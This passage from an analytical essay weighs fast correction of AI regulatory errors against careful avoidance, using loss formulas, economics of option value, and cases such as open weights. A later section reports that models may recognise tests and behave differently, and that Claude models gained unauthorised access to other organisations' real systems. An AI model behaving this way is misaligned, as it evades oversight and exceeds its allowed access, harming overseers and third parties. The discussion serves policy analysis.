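| Italy's block on ChatGPT | 29 days | OpenAI met conditions | Yes |
| India's permission advisory | 14 days | Industry criticism; unclear text | Yes, if it was binding |
| US executive order on AI | Nearly 15 months | Change of government | Yes |
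| US chip diffusion rule | 4 months | Change of government; industry and foreign objections | Mostly not |

None of these changes was based mainly on a measurement of what an existing rule had achieved. The nudification ban comes closest, because legislators were responding to actual harm rather than a forecast. The Commission had complaints about the costs of the literacy duty but no evidence on its benefits. Researchers measured the effects of Italy's block, but the authority lifted it for other reasons. These are the best-known cases, not a representative sample, so less prominent rules may have had better-documented corrections.

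Loring and Ramsden see a wider retreat from AI regulation. Canada's federal AI bill lapsed in January 2025, the EU withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI the next month, and Britain confirmed in March 2026 that it had no AI bill. It would be odd for so many governments to change course at once if each had been learning from its own rules. Fear of losing business to less regulated countries could explain the timing, and so could the fact that several governments made the same mistake of writing ambitious laws before they had the standards and staff to apply them. Loring and Ramsden think both played a part.

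As Collingridge would have expected, changing a rule before it takes effect costs little, because companies haven't yet redesigned their products around it. But legislators who change a rule this early know little more about its effects than they did when they passed it. Colorado spent two years arguing about its law and still has no evidence of whether it would have worked.

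## When does fast correction beat careful avoidance, and when does it fail?

Colorado replaced its AI law before the law had helped or harmed anyone, so the state learned little from it. A regulator usually has to leave its decisions in force for a while, including the bad ones, to get evidence about them. Whether that is wise depends on how many bad decisions it makes, how long they last and what damage remains after it corrects them.

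A simple formula combines these:

expected loss per decision = p(hT + I)

In this formula, p is the chance that a decision is wrong, h is the harm a wrong decision causes each month, and T is the correction time in months. I is the harm that happens however quickly the regulator acts and that correction can't undo, such as a pesticide poisoning an aquifer in its first month.

Suppose one country has a fast regime and another has a deliberative one, and a wrong decision does 1 unit of harm a month in both:

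| | Fast regime | Deliberative regime |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Correction time in months (T) | 6 | 48 |
| Expected loss if I = 0 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Expected loss if I = 15 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Expected loss if I = 30 | 10.8 | 7.8 |

Without irreversible harm, the fast regime loses less than half as much as the deliberative one, although it makes three times as many mistakes. Fast correction is better here as long as the irreversible harm, I, is smaller than 15 months of ordinary harm. As I grows, correction time matters less. At I = 1,000, the fast regime loses almost three times as much as the deliberative one because it makes three times as many mistakes.

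The formula leaves out the harm caused by waiting for a decision. If the deliberative regime takes an extra year to decide and each month of waiting causes 0.25 units of harm, the delay adds 3 units, which cancels the regime's whole advantage at I = 30. People suffer that harm even when the decision turns out to be right.

A regulator that readily reverses itself will also reverse some good decisions. Suppose the fast regime reverses one in five of its correct decisions, or 14% of all its decisions. With I = 0, each mistaken reversal would have to cause about 21 units of harm to cancel the regime's lead. Most probably cause less, but the 2018 loosening of American bank rules may be an exception.

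Missed errors weaken the case for speed more, because a short correction procedure helps little if the regulator seldom learns that it needs to use it. Suppose the fast regime corrects four-fifths of its errors in 6 months but overlooks the rest for ten years. Its average correction time rises from 6 months to almost 29, and its expected loss rises from 1.8 to 8.6, well above the deliberative regime's 4.8, even though none of the harm is irreversible.

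Harm can also grow over time, for example as a product spreads. If the monthly harm doubles every six months, a mistake that lasts 48 months does 255 times as much damage as one that lasts 6, compared with 8 times as much if the harm is steady. That favours acting early, even on limited evidence. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* compares this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows much about the disease and may be useless once it has spread.

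### How much correction should a regulator buy?

Croy's objection to Collingridge applies to this formula. A regulator must estimate p, h and I before choosing a regime, but for a new technology it may not know any of them. Since people can't predict the consequences of their decisions, Collingridge wanted them to favour ones that are easy to correct. Croy answers that monitoring costs money, and that nobody can say how much to spend on it without some prediction. In 1908 nobody could have budgeted for measuring the air pollution from cars, because nobody had the instruments or expected the problem. Even if some mistakes are certain to happen, they may be so rare or trivial that monitoring for them is a waste. An urgent goal, such as finding a cure for AIDS, may also justify a less flexible approach.

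Croy is equally doubtful about the advice to keep options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, so counting them is pointless. Only the number of good options left matters, and identifying those also requires prediction.

Collingridge thought people could judge a system's flexibility by looking at the system itself, without knowing what would happen to it. Genus and Stirling explain that when nobody knows what fixing a mistake would cost, the option with low fixed costs is preferable, because people lose less money if they have to abandon it. Experience with similar decisions can also help. A regulator doesn't need to predict the future of AI to know that it can rewrite its own guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But this shows only which option is easier to correct, not whether the difference is worth what is given up for it, which was Croy's question.

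A better reply is that the regulator doesn't need exact numbers. In the example, it only has to know whether the irreversible harm, I, is above or below 15. Officials may not know whether a confusing label on a chatbot will do 0.1 or 2 units of irreversible harm, but they can be fairly sure that it won't do 15. This reply works for most everyday rules, but it fails when informed people disagree about whether the irreversible harm is close to zero or enormous, as they do about the most advanced AI.

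Croy treats foresight as a matter of degree. Someone assessing electric cars in 1990 could predict much more than someone assessing cars in 1908. When people know only a little, he recommends pursuing several options at once and making sure that some are easy to correct. In regulation, this could mean letting different states try different rules. That could work for hiring software, whose harms mostly stay where employers use it. It works badly for dangers that cross borders, because one state's experiment can harm even a careful neighbour.

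### Errors that markets correct

Sometimes a regulator's error ends without the regulator acting. Frank Easterbrook, an American law professor and later a federal judge, made this argument about antitrust law, which restricts monopolies and price-fixing. A company that charges monopoly prices attracts rivals who want a share of the profit, and their competition lowers prices. Easterbrook (1981) therefore expected that "rival firms should outstrip courts in rectifying monopoly".

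Frank Easterbrook developed the idea in an influential 1984 article, "The Limits of Antitrust". Its goal, quoted in TOTM's *'The Limits of Antitrust' by Frank Easterbrook*, was to minimise the total cost of harmful practices that escape condemnation, useful practices that courts condemn or deter, and the legal system itself. Easterbrook argued that competition gradually reduces the damage when a court wrongly allows a harmful practice, but when a court wrongly condemns a useful one, the precedent stops every other company from using it and the benefits may be lost for good. He concluded that courts should lean towards permission. McChesney (2010), in *Easterbrook on Errors*, explains that the argument extends to cartels because each member can gain by undercutting the others, so agreements to fix prices tend to break down.

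The conclusion depends heavily on how long each kind of error lasts. Suppose that a wrongly tolerated monopoly lasts 3 years, a wrong precedent lasts 20, and both do the same harm per year. A court should then condemn a practice only if it is at least 87% sure that the practice is harmful (20 ÷ 23). If the monopoly lasts 20 years and the precedent 10, 33% is enough (10 ÷ 30).

Easterbrook's critics mostly attack these assumptions. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, accepts that comparing the costs of errors is a neutral method, but argues that antitrust conservatives apply it with false beliefs about markets and courts. These include the beliefs that new competitors reliably correct monopoly, that cartels are unstable, and that bad precedents outlast market power. Even a sympathetic article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (2020) concludes that Easterbrook's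 view of the relative harms needs some adjustment.

The dispute has affected policy. In a 2008 report on monopolies, the US Justice Department recommended a wide margin of safety against wrongful condemnation. The FTC, which had worked on the same review, strongly disagreed. The department withdrew the report in May 2009, under a new administration, so this too may have been a reversal rather than a correction.

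Outside antitrust, markets correct an over-permissive error only if customers notice the problem and can go elsewhere. A chatbot that gives useless answers will lose its users. But employers may keep buying a hiring system that unfairly rejects good applicants, because they rarely find out how well those applicants would have done. Competition also can't undo irreversible harm.

### The value of waiting

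In 1974, two economics papers explained why irreversible decisions deserve extra caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher wrote about developing natural land, and Claude Henry wrote about irreversible investments more generally.

Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam. There is a 50% chance that the valley is ordinary, in which case the dam is worth 100, and a 50% chance that it contains something irreplaceable, in which case the dam does net damage of 80. Building now has an expected value of 10 (half of 100 minus half of 80), so it looks worthwhile.

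Now suppose that a year of research would reveal which kind of valley it is, and that waiting reduces the value of a good dam from 100 to 90. The government would then build only if the valley is ordinary, so the expected value of waiting is 45 (half of 90). That is 35 more than the expected value of building now, which is also positive. Economists call the value of being able to decide later, with better information, option value. A government that compares only average costs and benefits will overlook it and build too many dams.

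This holds even if the government doesn't dislike risk, but only if the decision is hard to reverse. If the government could drain the valley after a year and restore everything, it should build at once, provided the year of flooding did less than 10 of damage. Waiting also has to produce information. If the government does nothing during the year, it loses a year of electricity and learns nothing.

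### Disasters without a second attempt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2002 paper that trial and error can't work for existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's potential. With these risks, he wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". Nobody would be left to correct an error that caused human extinction. He also warned that our institutions and habits may be badly suited to existential risks because they evolved through experience with smaller disasters.

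Correction time drops out of the formula, and only the chance of error matters. That seems right for the disaster itself, but near misses, small accidents and laboratory tests may reveal weaknesses in a regulator's rules beforehand. A regulator facing an existential risk should therefore also want to correct its safety rules quickly, but its evidence has to come from before the disaster.

The argument can also justify banning almost anything that someone can connect to human extinction, because if I is large enough, even a tiny chance of error outweighs any benefit. A regulator therefore has to ask how plausible the connection is and whether a ban would reduce the danger. A ban that moves research to a less careful country might increase the danger.

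Wildavsky generally preferred recovery to prevention, but in *Searching for Safety* he thought prevention worked best when people can predict the danger and know what to do about it. For example, a dam operator who knows how high the river rises each spring should build for that height. When people have neither kind of knowledge, he recommended keeping general resources, such as money, skills and spare capacity, that help with many kinds of trouble.

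Bostrom would therefore treat our lack of experience with an unprecedented danger from AI as a reason to be more careful, while Wildavsky would take it as a reason to doubt that anyone knows which precautions will help. Wildavsky is probably right that general resources are useful against unknown threats, but they help only the people who survive the first such threat.

### Restrictions can do permanent harm too

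A restriction can do permanent harm, even though it can look safe because a regulator can always lift it later. Lifting it doesn't bring back a patient who died waiting for a drug, and it may not revive a bankrupt company or recover the knowledge its staff would have gained. Over-restrictive errors therefore have their own I in the formula.

Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, argues that precautionary rules prevent the trial and error through which engineers make products cheaper and safer. They can also miss harms that nobody anticipated, since some problems appear only in use. And once governments have written a rule, they may forget it. He cites a 2017 survey by consultants at Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never changed. (Wagner and colleagues found that most of the rules they traced had changed, but they looked at only three agencies.)

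Thierer would still allow the strictest controls, but only for harms that are very likely, concrete, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct danger to people's lives, and he thinks autonomous weapons qualify. It is unclear how many of these criteria a harm must meet. If one is enough, an irreversible harm qualifies even if it is unlikely. If a harm must also be very likely, the test would exclude most of the disasters that worry Bostrom.

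How much a delay matters also depends on whose losses count. In another paper, from 2003, Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years in colonising space, if the aim is to maximise total welfare, including that of the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Someone who gives more weight to people alive today will care much more about a ten-year delay, since many of them will die during it.

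### Learning about AI by using it

Option value depends on learning something while waiting, and economists disagree about whether waiting would teach us much about AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it would. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back. In simplified form, a sector should adopt the new technology when:

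gain from using it now > rate at which disaster is expected × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

If every sector could always switch back, the right-hand side would be zero, and each sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. When adoption can't always be reversed, the best policy is to adopt gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that a disastrous technology would reveal itself at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, they should still put the chance at about 8%.

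Surprisingly, faster progress can justify slower adoption. If a disaster would be very damaging, and a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, faster progress raises the possible loss. It also makes the technology so valuable in the long run that a short delay matters relatively little. Private companies will adopt the technology too quickly if they don't bear all the harm, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily prohibiting it in the most dangerous sectors.

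They assume that people learn at the same speed however much they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much depends on this. He compares learning in a laboratory with learning from actual use, where wider adoption makes a hidden harm more likely to show. The table gives the effect of each on early adoption, compared with a world in which nobody learns anything:

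| How people learn | If they can stop using AI | If they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| From actual use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| In a laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI on current evidence, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

Take an invented case with two periods. AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does 4 of damage per period if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, society should adopt AI if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. If using it widely in the first period would reveal the truth, and people could then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to about 39%. Society accepts an expected loss at first because the information is worth more. (Gans's draft prints the formula for this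 limit with a minus sign where the algebra requires a plus, and the 39% comes from the corrected version.)

If people could not stop using AI once they had adopted it, full adoption would be best only if the chance of harm were below about 15%. At 20%, society should adopt AI to about 69% of the possible extent and wait for more information. So the best level of adoption can be very different for the same chance of harm, depending on whether people can abandon the technology.

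A laboratory can test whether an AI model helps with hacking before anyone releases it. It can't easily show how students will study after five years with an AI tutor, because that depends on how teachers, parents and exams adapt. Gans thinks laboratory tests are weakest for such broad effects on behaviour. But Acemoglu and Lensman use AI in schools as their example of something that may be impossible to roll back. If both claims are right, schools have to use AI to discover its long-term effects, and by then they may be unable to give it up. Trying AI in some schools and comparing them with others would reveal some of these effects while limiting the damage.

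### Model weights that nobody can recall

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet can withdraw a dangerous version within a day. But if it publishes the weights, people make copies that neither the company nor a regulator can recall. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online.

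When a model's weights are public, detecting a mistake and deciding how to correct it could both be quick, but undoing the release might never be finished. A regulator could ban further distribution, which would stop some law-abiding users, but anyone planning a crime could keep their copy. The model's safeguards are little help because users can often remove them with further training.

An irreversible release doesn't always cause irreversible harm, however. A published model that can write poems but can't help with anything dangerous may never need to be recalled. Publishing weights also lets outside researchers examine a model, and lets smaller companies build products without depending on a few large companies. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights.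 It recommended monitoring the risks so that the government could act later. Under that approach, the government can still restrict future models, but it can't recall those already published.

A company that offers a model over the internet for a period before publishing the weights has a chance to find dangerous abilities while it can still withdraw the model. This period won't reveal everything that people might do after removing the safeguards, so the company would need to test for that separately.

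### Errors that tests may not find

Fast correction also fails when nobody can tell that something is wrong. This is a particular worry with misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, discusses the danger in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, making separate arguments about threats that people could reverse and threats that they could not. It acknowledges, as a limitation of its assessment, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Overall, it concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.

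METR reviewed that conclusion in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

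If the models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, the evidence for their safety gets weaker as models become more capable. A regulator that accepted the low rating in August could not assume that it still held a year later, and might not be able to tell from the existing tests when it had stopped being true.

Outside review can still correct some mistakes. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research, and expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from such AI had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

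Anthropic has also been slow to find simpler failures. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its automated filters against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A first search of about 141,000 records of the models' work missed one of these cases, from January 2026, because it left out some relevant records. Anthropic found those records in August while collecting material for METR.

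Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. The response was thorough, and few companies publish so much about their own failures. But the evidence of the January case had been in the company's files for about seven months. A model deliberately hiding something could be much harder to catch.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for testing whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has made the models safer or only better at the tests. Until that changes, a regulator can't promise to correct its mistakes about misalignment quickly, because it doesn't know how long it would take to find them.

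### A mixed rule

These arguments suggest that a regulator should focus on avoiding errors where the harm would be irreversible or hard to detect, and on correcting other errors quickly.

In the example with the two regimes, suppose that half of all decisions carry no irreversible harm and half carry 30 units. Using either regime for every decision gives an average loss of 6.3. Using the fast regime for decisions without irreversible harm and the deliberative regime for the rest reduces the average loss to 4.8.

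Somebody has to sort the decisions, so a milder form of Croy's objection still applies. If officials wrongly sort one in five decisions of each kind, the average loss rises to 5.4, which is still lower than under either regime alone. Sorting keeps this advantage as long as officials do better than chance.

Officials should be more cautious when the possible harm is larger. If the dangerous decisions carry 300 units of irreversible harm, using the fast regime for one of them adds 57 units to the expected loss, while using the deliberative regime for a harmless decision adds only 3. Officials should then choose the deliberative regime whenever they see more than a 5% chance that a decision is dangerous (3 ÷ (57 + 3)). This rule could send many harmless decisions to the deliberative regime, and the losses from delaying them would raise the threshold.

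Many decisions also don't fit neatly into either group:

| Decision | Can people undo the harm? | Would anyone notice it? | Sensible approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a chatbot must identify itself | Mostly | Yes, users can complain | Choose a wording, test it and change it quickly |
| Allowing a new hiring system | Partly, but lost jobs and income are hard to restore | Only with data on rejected applicants | Require the data first, then correct quickly |
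| Publishing the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon | No | Perhaps only after an attack | Test thoroughly before release |
| Refusing a medical AI system that would save lives | Not for patients who die waiting | Rarely | Allow supervised trials and set a date to reconsider |

The mixed rule is hardest to apply in the medical case, because a mistake in either direction could kill people, and a regulator can't avoid both mistakes by being cautious. The regulator has to compare the two risks and look for a smaller step, such as a trial in a few hospitals, that would provide evidence without exposing everyone.

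Interest groups will also try to influence which harms are treated as reversible. A company can describe almost any product as easy to withdraw, and an opponent can describe almost any harm as permanent. Officials could make these claims easier to check by asking the company to show how quickly it could withdraw the product and what would happen to its customers, and by asking the opponent to explain what would prevent recovery.

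Even where harm is irreversible, a regulator may need to act fast. If a company plans to publish model weights that may be dangerous next week, a year-long review will finish too late. A quick temporary order to delay the release would keep the choice open while officials examine the evidence. The order could be a mistake, so it should expire after a short period unless the regulator can justify extending it. If the weights turn out to be safe, the company can publish them a few months late.
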